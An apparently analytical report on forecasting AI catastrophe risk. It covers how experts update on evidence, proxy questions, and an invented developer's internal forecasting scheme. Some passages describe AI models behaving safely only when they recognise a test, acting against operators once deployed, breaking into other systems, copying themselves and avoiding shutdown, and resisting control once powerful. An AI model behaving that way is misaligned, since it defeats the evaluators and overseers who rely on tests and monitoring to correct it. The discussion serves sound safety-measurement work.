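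In McCaslin and colleagues' study, a question about revenue from deep learning had the second-highest value of information (VOI) for superforecasters among questions resolving by 2030. A set of proxy questions only about benchmarks would be easier to forecast and produce better-looking scores, but it might leave out the developments that forecasters consider more informative about catastrophe.

The survey also adds a little evidence on the claim about people. Respondents who expected such AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that people with longer timelines needn't expect slower progress on benchmarks, because they may just think benchmarks are less informative about real work. RE-Bench's tasks, for example, provide clear feedback and can mostly be done one at a time, unlike research on a codebase with millions of lines.

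### A biological warning sign that came early

Experts expect near-term progress to change the risk of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 2% chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. These figures are what experts say they would believe in each case, and nobody will know until 2030 whether they would change their minds that much.

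In one study, however, the condition was met within months. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert forecast was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this before 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already matched a top team by April 2025.

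By their own figures, the experts should have raised their risk estimates about fivefold. Parry and colleagues' later survey found no sign of such an increase. Its median was again 0.3%, even though it defined an outbreak more broadly, including events that caused $1 trillion in damage without mass deaths. But the two surveys had different respondents, so we can't tell from the second whether people in the first revised their estimates as they had said they would.

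Experts might have had several reasons for not raising their estimates. They might have thought less of the test once a model had passed it, or expected AI companies to respond with better safeguards. Or they might never have expected to be held to a number they gave for one of 13 hypothetical scenarios. A developer would want to know which reason applied, because the first means the test was a poor proxy and the last means its VOI score was unreliable.

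### Changing estimates after a laboratory trial

Parry and colleagues asked the same people twice. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. It gave some of them, chosen at random, access to language models as well as the internet. The median forecaster expected 27% of the group with language models and 12% of the group without them to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

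Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters saw these results and estimated the risk of an outbreak again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. So the trial mattered to many of them, but almost half kept the same estimate after a result that had surprised most forecasters.

The forecasters had also estimated the outbreak risk for different results of a future trial with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the group with language models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. This suggests that forecasters who expected a success rate of about 27% should cut their risk estimate by more than half on learning it was 5%, but the actual cut was a third. The comparison is rough, because the hypothetical trial was a year later and medians can hide how individuals changed their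 estimates, but it suggests that people moved less than their own answers implied.

By contrast, *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) found in an online experiment that people estimate probabilities less accurately when the evidence is hypothetical. Participants saw two bags containing different mixes of blue and orange balls. A computer secretly chose a bag and drew a ball from it. Some participants saw the ball's colour and then estimated the probability that it came from each bag. Others had to say in advance what they would estimate for each colour. Their errors were about a third larger, and they tended to adjust their estimates too little. When participants considered only one hypothetical colour, errors were more than 50% larger than when participants saw the ball.

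Thinking about both colours side by side removed the extra error only when blue and orange were equally strong evidence. With AI warning signs, the two outcomes are usually not equally strong evidence, because people learn much more from a serious break-in than from another quarter without one. If the result carries over, people will react to a real warning sign more strongly than they predicted, and the VOI scores based on their predictions are too low.

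However, forecasters can dispute a surprising result about AI more easily than the color of a ball, because they can object that the study was badly designed or that a better one is due next year. They may therefore both underestimate how much evidence should move them and overestimate how readily they will accept it. Only a record of how much the same people said they would update and how much they did can show which error is larger for AI risk.

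### Did the 2026 incidents change anyone's mind?

The break-ins of summer 2026 gave people a good reason to reconsider their estimates. The LEAP survey provides a useful baseline because it ran from May 19 to June 10, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The nearest comparison from after the attack comes from AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading models. Both sources estimate the chance of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity:

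| Deadline | LEAP experts, May–June | AI models, September 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |

The earlier figures in the table come from people and the later ones from AI models, which might have given the same answers in May, so the table isn't evidence that the risk tripled over the summer. The models also disagreed, with forecasts for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. Part of the institute's argument for trusting the models is that one of them matched superforecasters on its benchmark in July 2026. This again assumes that accuracy on near-term questions carries over to forecasts of catastrophic risk, and the XPT supports that assumption no better for models than for people.

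Individual statements and opinion surveys don't establish whether near-term questions track catastrophic risk either. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports a senior researcher's estimate from September, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. Without the researcher's estimate from June, we can't tell whether it had changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. But a researcher could come to support a slowdown because companies had handled their tests badly, without thinking extinction any more likely.

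Another possible baseline is a study of 272 experts that MIT researchers ran in late 2025. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. These estimates are far higher than LEAP's 0.3%, but in this study a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A new survey could show a change from either study only if it used the same definition and, ideally, the same people.

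So this evidence doesn't show whether the incidents changed people's estimates of catastrophe. LEAP surveys a standing panel, so it could find out by putting the May questions to the same experts again and asking what had changed their minds. A developer could have learned more from its own staff if it had asked them in June what they would believe after such a break-in.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

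Even if people update exactly as they promised, the answer to a proxy question may be weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Medical researchers have a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements such as blood pressure that they use in place of outcomes such as death because they can be measured sooner.

The best-known failure involved heart-attack survivors. Those with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. The drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they suppressed the irregular beats: after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

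In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when a surrogate can stand in for the real outcome. If U is the outcome, S the surrogate result and Z the treatment, its central condition is

P(U | S, Z) = P(U | S).

Once researchers know the surrogate result, learning which treatment the patient received should not change their prediction of the outcome. Irregular heartbeats were correlated with death, but they failed this condition in CAST because the drugs affected survival in ways that the heartbeat measurements didn't capture.

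For a proxy question about AI, S could be a safety test result and Z whatever the developer did to get it. The condition fails if two models have the same score but pose different risks because one passed by being safe and the other passed through special preparation. Nobody can test the condition when the outcome is extinction, but a team can ask what would make it fail.

### Models that recognise a test

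A model might behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. More capable models will probably be better at telling them apart.

In an invented example, one model in ten would act against its operators when deployed. A test catches 80% of these unsafe models if they don't recognise the test, and none if they do. Safe models always pass.

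| Unsafe models that recognise the test | Models that pass | Unsafe share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 2.2% |
| Half | 96% | 6.3% |
| All | 100% | 10% |

As more unsafe models recognise a safety test and pass it, the pass rate rises and the test becomes less informative. A forecaster who predicted the rise would get a good score, but a manager who took it as a sign of safety would be wrong. If all the unsafe models recognise the test, the developer learns nothing new from a pass.

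A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so one check is to compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in monitored real work. If it breaks rules once per thousand hours at work but never in tests, the tests are a poor proxy for real use. Questions about incidents in real use are less affected by this problem, although a model could also learn to recognise monitoring.

### Developers who train to the measure

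Once a measurement matters to a company, its staff have a reason to improve that number. Some respondents in the AI Digest survey forecast high scores on SWE-bench Verified because developers optimise their models for it, and Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise the score. For a programming benchmark, this may only lead customers to expect too much.

For a safety test, the result could be more like CAST. Training a model on examples from the test may remove the bad behaviour only in situations like those examples. Suppose the failure rate falls from 20% to 2% on the published test, but only from 20% to 15% on similar problems the developer has never used in training. Most of the apparent improvement is then specific to the test. A proxy question should therefore resolve on problems held back from the training team, and the company shouldn't use the same score to set bonuses.

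Forecasting can make the problem worse. If staff know that a published question will be resolved by a test and that management cares about the forecast, they may concentrate on passing that test. The organiser can reduce this temptation by hiding some questions from the teams whose work decides the answers.

### Mitigation that breaks the link

Sometimes a warning sign appears but the danger doesn't follow, because people respond. In the biological-risk study, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. With two safeguards, the estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the 0.3% baseline. AI companies would protect their models against attempts to get round their restrictions, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

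A question about the dangerous ability alone would treat both situations as the same "yes". If a forecaster thinks that there is a 70% chance of both safeguards after such a result, their risk estimate should be

0.7 × 0.4% + 0.3 × 1.25% = 0.655%.

Once it is clear whether the safeguards exist, the estimate should move to one of the two figures. An expert who promised to move to 1.25% but stayed near 0.4% might have a good reason. It is therefore worth adding a second question about the response, with its own deadline, and asking for the risk under each combination of answers.

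People can also draw the wrong lesson when mitigation succeeds. If a company prevents harm by acting on every bad test result, the data will show no relationship between bad results and harm. Someone who then dropped the tests as uninformative would lose the warnings that allowed the company to prevent harm.

### Catastrophes that give no early sign

A proxy may also track ordinary accidents well without tracking the risk of disaster at all. On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that a low rate of personal injuries had given BP a misleading picture of safety at the plant. Injury rates mostly reflect events like falls and cuts. Precautions against those would not have prevented the explosion, which happened after workers overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while key instruments were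 giving false readings or no warning.

An AI developer could make the same mistake by using the number of small incidents to judge the risk of catastrophe. Better monitoring and clearer instructions might prevent most unauthorised purchases and file deletions without reducing the risk from a model that behaves well until it has enough power to resist control.

A forecaster can allow for this by estimating how much of the risk would come without the warning sign. Suppose someone puts the risk at 3%, gives the sign a 20% chance of appearing, and thinks a third of the risk would come without it. If the sign doesn't appear, the risk is 1% ÷ 0.8, or 1.25%. If two-thirds would come without the sign, the risk is 2.5%, only slightly below the original 3%. Asking for this share directly would help identify forecasters who treat the sign's absence as proof of safety.

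Harms of intermediate size can provide a partial check. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median forecast also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together, the two medians imply about a 16% chance by that year. If such an event occurred after years of falling incident counts and good test results, a developer would have strong evidence that it was tracking the wrong things. If the measurements did give warning, there would be more reason to trust them for similar harms, but not necessarily for a takeover.

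### Registering an update in advance

A team can't test whether a near-term answer predicts extinction, but it can test whether its own forecasters update as they said they would. It would work like this:

1. Choose a few questions that will resolve within a year, each with at least a 10% chance of either answer.
2. Ask each forecaster for their current risk estimate, the probability of "yes", and the risk they would believe after each answer.
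3. Have them write down what would justify ignoring the promised update, such as a new safeguard or evidence that the model had recognised the test.
4. Store the answers with a date, where nobody can edit them.
5. Ask for the risk estimate again shortly before the question resolves, to separate the effect of the answer from the effect of other news.
6. Within two weeks of the resolution, ask once more, without showing people their earlier answers.

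The last request needs to come without a reminder of the earlier promise, because people like to appear consistent. Someone who sees that they promised 10% may write 10% whatever they now think. After they answer, the organiser can show them the promise and ask them to explain any difference.

It is best to compare the promised and actual moves in log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], because a move from 1% to 2% is a much bigger change of mind than one from 20% to 21%. Here are four invented employees whose estimates had not changed before the question resolved "yes":

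| Employee | Before | Promised | Actual | Share of the promised move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3% | 10% | 5% | 42% |
| Ben | 1% | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| Chloe | 20% | 35% | 20% | 0% |
| Dev | 5% | 8% | 12% | 190% |

For the whole group, the sum of the actual moves divided by the sum of the promised moves is 67%. This ratio is better than an average of the last column, which one person who had promised a tiny move could dominate.

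Each forecaster's row is worth discussing for a different reason. Chloe may have decided that the event was less serious than she had imagined, in which case the question needs tighter criteria. Or she may have explained away evidence that she had agreed in advance would count. Her note about what would justify ignoring the update should help to distinguish these two explanations. Dev may have learned something from details of the event that the question didn't cover, and the next question could ask about that directly.

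The results can also correct VOI scores. For small shifts in belief, VOI is roughly proportional to the square of the shift. Event A in the earlier VOI example would remove about 12% of a forecaster's uncertainty if their estimate moved from 3% to 10% after a "yes" and to 1.25% after a "no". If the estimate actually moves only half as far in each direction, to 6.5% and about 2.1%, the event removes about 3%. Modest under-reaction can therefore turn one of the best questions in a set into an ordinary one.

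One event is not enough to establish such a habit, because everyone is reacting to the same news. The organiser needs perhaps ten resolved questions, including some that resolve "no", since people may react to alarming news but not to its absence. It would also help to have a random half of the staff register their updates and ask the other half only for risk estimates before and after each question resolves. If the people who registered move further, then registering an update makes people take evidence more seriously, which would be useful in itself.

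A group could update as it promised and still reach a wrong estimate, for example if every dangerous model recognises that it is being tested. The organiser should therefore read the record of updates alongside checks on the proxy, such as results on held-back problems and behaviour in real work. If staff keep their promises and the proxy passes those checks, the developer has some reason to act on the next answer. If staff ignore the answers they said would matter, the developer should find out why before buying more forecasts.

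## Assembling and running a question set inside an AI developer

Larkfield is an invented AI developer that plans to release its next model, Lark 5, in September 2027. About 200 of its employees have agreed to forecast what might go wrong, starting in January. Each question relates to one of three outcomes that AI might cause by 2100: extinction, mass death or loss of control. The first two use the XPT's thresholds for extinction and catastrophe, and loss of control means that humans permanently lose the power to overrule AI systems.

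These are the titles of the ten questions, each of which also needs full resolution criteria. All dates are in 2027.

| Name | Outcome behind it | Question | Deadline | Source | Resolver | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Loss of control | Will METR report an 80% time horizon of at least 12 hours for a public model? | June 30 | METR's website | Outside pair | Brier |
| Tester | Loss of control | Will an outside tester find that Lark 5 can copy itself, obtain money and avoid shutdown? | August 31 | Tester's sealed report | Outside pair | Brier |
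| Declaration | Loss of control | If the tester finds all three abilities, will Larkfield place Lark 5 at its top risk level within 30 days? | September 30 | Larkfield's risk report | Outside pair | Brier, or void if the tester does not |
| Break-in | Loss of control | Will a Larkfield model enter another organisation's systems without permission between April and June? (One forecast if Larkfield adds network controls by March 31, one if it does not) | June 30, with proof by December 31 | Incident log, or a report by the victim or a regulator | Outside auditor | Brier, on the branch that happens |
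| Incident rate | Loss of control | Will Larkfield's models take more unauthorised actions per million monitored agent-hours in April–June than in January–March? | June 30 | Incident log and computing records | Outside auditor | Brier |
| Rival | Loss of control | Will a rival say that one of its models has reached its top risk level for AI self-improvement? | December 31 | Rivals' risk reports | Outside pair | Brier |
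| Laboratory | Mass death | In a trial that Larkfield is funding, will at least 25% of novices with language models complete the core virus-related tasks? | November 30 | The laboratory's report | Outside pair | Brier |
| Release | Loss of control | If Larkfield releases Lark 5 by September 30, will the model cause an incident within 90 days that the company must report to a regulator? (One forecast for each possible finding by the tester) | December 29 | Reports to regulators | Outside auditor | Brier, on the branch that happens |
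| Two teams | Extinction | What median probability of extinction will the other team give? | February 28 | The other team's forecasts | Outside auditor checks the sums | Squared distance between logarithms |
| Panel | Loss of control | What median probability of loss of control will 15 outside forecasters give in December? (One forecast for each possible finding by the tester) | December 15 | The panel's answers | Outside pair | Squared error, on the branch that happens |

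### Why these questions and not others

Twelve employees first tried out 40 candidate questions. Each person spent about 20 minutes on each of ten questions, so every candidate got three ratings. The organiser looked for questions with a high value of information (VOI) and uncertain answers, then made sure some would resolve by the summer.

The time-horizon question mainly gives everyone an early score from a source that Larkfield's staff can't influence. The tester question adapts the one that did most to narrow the gap between skeptics and worried participants in the adversarial collaboration. Larkfield is paying for the test, so it should get an answer about its own model before release. Forecasts on the declaration question then show whether staff expect management to admit to a bad result.

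The break-in question covers the kind of harm that AI developers' models caused in 2026. The incident-rate question is less dramatic, but it helps management tell whether models are getting safer or merely doing less work. The 25% threshold in the laboratory question is one of the hypothetical results that Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about. Funding the trial makes it likely that a result will be available to resolve the question.

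The release question is the most useful for a decision that Larkfield actually has to make. Asking about each of the tester's possible findings reduces selection bias. The last two questions are the only ones directly about the ultimate outcomes, so Larkfield has to score them against other people's forecasts. (Nobody can enter zero for the two-teams question, because zero has no logarithm.)

Here are some of the candidates the organiser rejected:

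| Candidate | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100, scored by the outcome? | Nobody could pay the winners if the answer were "yes" |
| Will Lark 5 score at least 90% on a public programming benchmark? | The answer was almost certain and changed nobody's risk estimate |
| Will revenue from deep learning double by 2029? | It is informative but resolves too late for this set |
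| Will Larkfield release Lark 5 by September 30? | Someone could use the forecast to bet on a public market |
| Will most Larkfield staff become more worried about AI? | Staff would decide the answer, and it would not show what had worried them |

### What Google asked its employees

Google has run the largest known internal markets. The first, Prophit, lasted from 2005 to 2011, and the second, Gleangen, opened in 2020. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, studied Prophit's first two and a half years, when it ran about 25 to 30 markets a quarter. They looked for bias towards outcomes that would be good for Google:

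| Type of market | Example | Too optimistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | How many users will Gmail have? | No |
| Performance | Will a product leave its test phase on time? | Yes |
| Company news | Will Google open an office in Russia? | Yes |
| External news | What hardware and software will people use to reach Google? | No |
| Fun | How good will the new *Star Wars* film be? | No outcome was better for Google |

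Traders were too optimistic only about things that Google's own employees controlled. In markets with two outcomes, contracts on the better outcome for Google cost 46 cents on average but paid out only about 20. New employees were especially optimistic. The bias was stronger just after Google's share price rose, and it shrank as people gained experience. Larkfield should expect similar optimism on its questions about break-ins, incident rates and releases, particularly if it is hiring quickly. For comparison, it could ask the same questions of a few outside forecasters who sign confidentiality agreements.

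Google's traders also tended to bet like the people who sat near them. If a colleague ten feet away had bet on an outcome, a trader was 12% to 20% more likely to take the same side. People on different floors agreed no more than people in different cities. So for the two-teams question, Larkfield could put everyone on a floor on the same team, although this might put most of its safety researchers on one team.

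The 25% reduction in squared error is weaker evidence that such markets beat experts than it appears. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found it in Ford's forecasts of weekly car sales, and the difference could be due to chance (p = .104).

Schwarz recounts that Prophit's creators saw it as a step towards a public product, and that despite its accuracy it lost support after they failed to win over US regulators. The difficulty with Gleangen was getting managers to use the forecasts. Those who planned data centres mostly accepted that the market would improve accuracy, but cared more about having forecasts they could explain and adjust. Earlier, at Google's sister company Waymo, Schwarz had shown a vice-president some staff forecasts of safety measurements. The vice-president said they would help divisions share information, which was the opposite of what he wanted.

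Gleangen's contest on language models also had the wrong questions. Employees forecast whether Google would add a language model to Gmail, but executives would have wanted to know whether Microsoft would add one to Outlook. Schwarz concludes that forecasts about competitors are much easier to use, because they don't embarrass anyone inside the company. Larkfield includes a question about a rival for this reason, but a set made up only of such questions would miss the risks that Larkfield's staff know best.

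Little is public about forecasting inside AI developers. Anthropic has announced an internal prediction market, but no AI developer seems to have published such a market's questions or record.

### When forecasters can change the answer

An employee who has forecast a break-in could leave a security hole open to make the forecast come true. The size of the temptation depends on how the company pays. Suppose Larkfield pays $20 × (1 − Brier score) for each question. Someone who honestly reports a probability of p expects

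$20 × [1 − p(1 − p)].

An employee who could cause the event would report 100%, cause it and get the full $20. If the event's probability without cheating is p, cheating gains them $20 × p(1 − p), which is 95 cents for an event with a 5% chance and never more than $5. In a prediction market, the same employee could spend $20 on contracts at 5 cents each, cause the event and collect $400. A capped scoring rule is much safer than a market for questions that staff can influence.

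A prize for the best forecaster would bring the problem back, because anyone who caused an event that everyone else thought unlikely would jump to the top of the ranking. A public leaderboard has the same flaw, so Larkfield tells people only their own scores. This gives them less incentive to forecast well. At Google, the quarterly prize budget of $10,000 came to only about $25 to $100 per active trader, and Schwarz says employees valued their place on the leaderboard even more than the prizes. Larkfield therefore has to rely more on people's interest in the subject and on managers visibly using the forecasts.

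Staff can also influence an answer in small ways. For example, an engineer might not log a minor incident because it would raise the incident rate. The auditor should therefore check a random sample of the agents' raw activity records for incidents that weren't logged. Anyone whose work largely decides an answer should forecast that question without pay.

### Confidential results

Some employees will have seen early test results for Lark 5. If they forecast alongside everyone else, they can win easily, and a sudden change in the median forecast may reveal what they know. Google left its most secret projects out of its prediction markets, and Ford invited only employees with relevant expertise.

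Larkfield closes the tester question on July 31, before the final tests begin. The tester gives the sealed report to the resolvers first, and they record the answer before any forecaster sees it. However, if the tester finds an immediate danger, it must tell Larkfield's security team at once, even if that spoils the question.

Even when the report is sealed, some people still know what they learned from earlier versions of the model. Larkfield therefore asks them to forecast separately and reports both groups' medians to management. If the test team's median is 60% and everyone else's is 20%, the company has learned that important information isn't reaching most of its staff.

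Leaving the test team out of the main median may reduce accuracy only slightly. In Google's markets, members of a project and their friends made about 10% of the trades on it. They tended to be optimistic and neither gained nor lost money overall. Experienced engineers at headquarters did better, perhaps because they knew a lot without having a stake in the project. But those markets were mostly about deadlines and user numbers, and someone who has watched a model avoid shutdown may have a bigger advantage over other forecasters.

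### Who should resolve questions about the company

If Larkfield's safety team decided whether a break-in had happened, it would be judging its own work, so the outside pair decides instead. The pair is one expert in AI testing and one person who has resolved forecasting questions before. The board appoints them for two years at a fixed fee, and neither may own Larkfield shares or make forecasts. They publish their reasons to all the forecasters, who have ten days to object. If the two disagree, a third person they chose in advance decides.

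The tester should not also be a resolver, because then nobody would check whether its report met the criteria. The auditor needs different skills and more access, since it has to read incident logs that the outside pair never sees.

Official standards for this kind of independence may be coming. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to advise on how independent and well qualified outside evaluators of the most advanced models should be. Any resulting standards would apply to evaluators, but a company could also use them to choose resolvers.

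### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Prophit once gave a very low probability that Google would hire a certain senior executive by the end of the quarter. The company had already missed this goal for six quarters. According to Cowgill and Zitzewitz, an executive joked about the forecast to the whole company. Managers then looked into the problem, changed the kind of candidate they wanted and made the hire the next quarter. If they had made the hire in the same quarter as the forecast, the traders who bet against it would have lost because managers acted on their warning.

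A fixed rule for acting on forecasts can even make every possible forecast wrong. Suppose Larkfield will tighten its network controls if its staff's median forecast of the chance of a break-in exceeds 20%. The true chance is 30% with the present controls and 5% with tighter ones. Any median forecast above 20% then lowers the chance to 5%, while any forecast of 20% or less leaves it at 30%.

The break-in question avoids this by asking for one probability without new controls and another with them, then scoring only the one that applies. An employee who answers 30% without the controls and 5% with them gets a good score if Larkfield adds the controls and no break-in follows. Managers also see how much staff expect the controls to help, though adding controls in response to private warnings would bias the comparison.

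Managers may also respond in a way the question didn't anticipate, such as cancelling the project that worried people. In that case the question is void, and each forecaster receives their average reward from the other questions. Larkfield records what it changed, the date, the median forecast that day and whether the forecast was a reason for the change. It should also record any attempted break-ins that the new measures stop, since these are evidence that the warning was right.

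Some managers will dislike such a record because a written 30% warning that nobody acted on would be hard to deny. Schwarz lists the wish for plausible deniability when projects fail as a known obstacle to corporate prediction markets. The difficulty of denying a written warning is also a good reason for the board to insist on keeping the record.

### Employees who bet on public markets

Larkfield's $20 cap achieves little if staff can bet thousands of dollars elsewhere. In December 2025, The Information reported that bets on OpenAI's next model release had reached nearly $10 million. Four accounts that had bet on a release by December 13 made over $13,000 between them when GPT-5.2 came out on December 11. The Information said this added to suspicions of insider trading. The bettors may just have been lucky, but OpenAI later dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction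 markets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes WIRED.

Such trading can also lead to criminal charges. National Law Review's *New Bets, New Risks* describes a May 2026 case in which US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using unreleased data on the year's most popular searches to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket. The engineer's lawyers argue the trading took place outside the United States. National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* notes that it is unclear whether the law covers contracts on such subjects, because the event may need to have some economic consequence.

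Some people want insiders to trade on prediction markets. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* argues that public markets could show policymakers what is happening inside AI labs, but admits they could also leak dangerous information. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that the platforms have courted people with inside information. Public prices might reveal a risk that a company was hiding, but an employee who can bet on an accident can also profit from causing one, and the employer can't limit that profit. Publishing the staff's median forecasts after a delay would give outsiders some of the same information without that incentive.

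An ordinary ban on trading company shares may not cover these bets. In October 2026, Apple added a clause on prediction markets to its insider trading policy. iLounge's *Prediction Markets Covered by Insider Trading Policy of Apple* reports that the clause forbids bets based on confidential information, including information about Apple's partners, and also applies to contractors and some family members. Larkfield could go further and ban all bets on AI developers, because it is hard to prove what someone knew when they placed a bet. It should also treat its internal forecasts as confidential, since a trader could profit from knowing the median staff forecast about a rival's model or a break-in.

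### Forecasts under the EU code

A developer may need some of these forecasts for regulators anyway. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign it define tiers for each large-scale risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far.

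The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts or work with other developers. The company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It also gathers information on wider trends, and the code suggests methods such as forecasting computing use and algorithmic efficiency. At least once a year, it reviews whether its safety framework suits how it expects to develop and use models over the next 12 months.

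The measure on timelines does not require companies to score their earlier estimates, but Larkfield could easily do so. Suppose its staff give a 15% chance of exceeding the current tier by June 2027, 40% by December 2027 and 75% by December 2028. Each date can be a separate question with its own Brier score. The EU's AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the framework, so Larkfield could not quietly change its old estimates.

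A future set could also include a conditional question based on the code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July 2026 officials and companies discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. Staff could forecast how likely Larkfield is to use its clause if a rival declares its top risk level.

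### A checklist for an auditor

A question set can get easier over time without anyone intending it, because organisers prefer questions that resolve without arguments and managers prefer ones that won't embarrass them. Average scores then improve, which can look like better forecasting. A perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.21 on events with a 30% chance, but less than 0.05 on events with a 5% chance. The auditor should therefore compare staff scores with those of a simple rule, such as repeating last year's rate, on the same questions.

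Some easy questions are useful. At Google, Cowgill and colleagues found that trading in fun and serious markets rose and fell together, so the fun ones may have kept people interested. Larkfield should label such questions and leave them out of the scores it reports to the board.

| What to check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Opening forecasts | Most are below 10% or above 90% |
| VOI ratings by a fresh group of staff | They fall from year to year while Brier scores improve |
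| Subjects | Benchmarks replace questions about incidents and the company's own decisions |
| Rejected candidates | Managers vetoed questions without giving a reason |
| Void questions | They are mostly ones where the company would have looked bad |
| Resolvers | The team under scrutiny chose them, or the company replaced them after an unwelcome answer |
| Incident log | The auditor's random sample contains incidents that staff never logged |
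| Sealed reports | Someone who forecast the question had seen the result |
| Rewards | One surprising event could earn an employee a large prize |
| Outside bets | The trading policy mentions shares but not prediction markets |
| Record of actions | Forecasts crossed the level for a review and nobody wrote down what happened next |
| Use | No manager can name a decision that a forecast changed |
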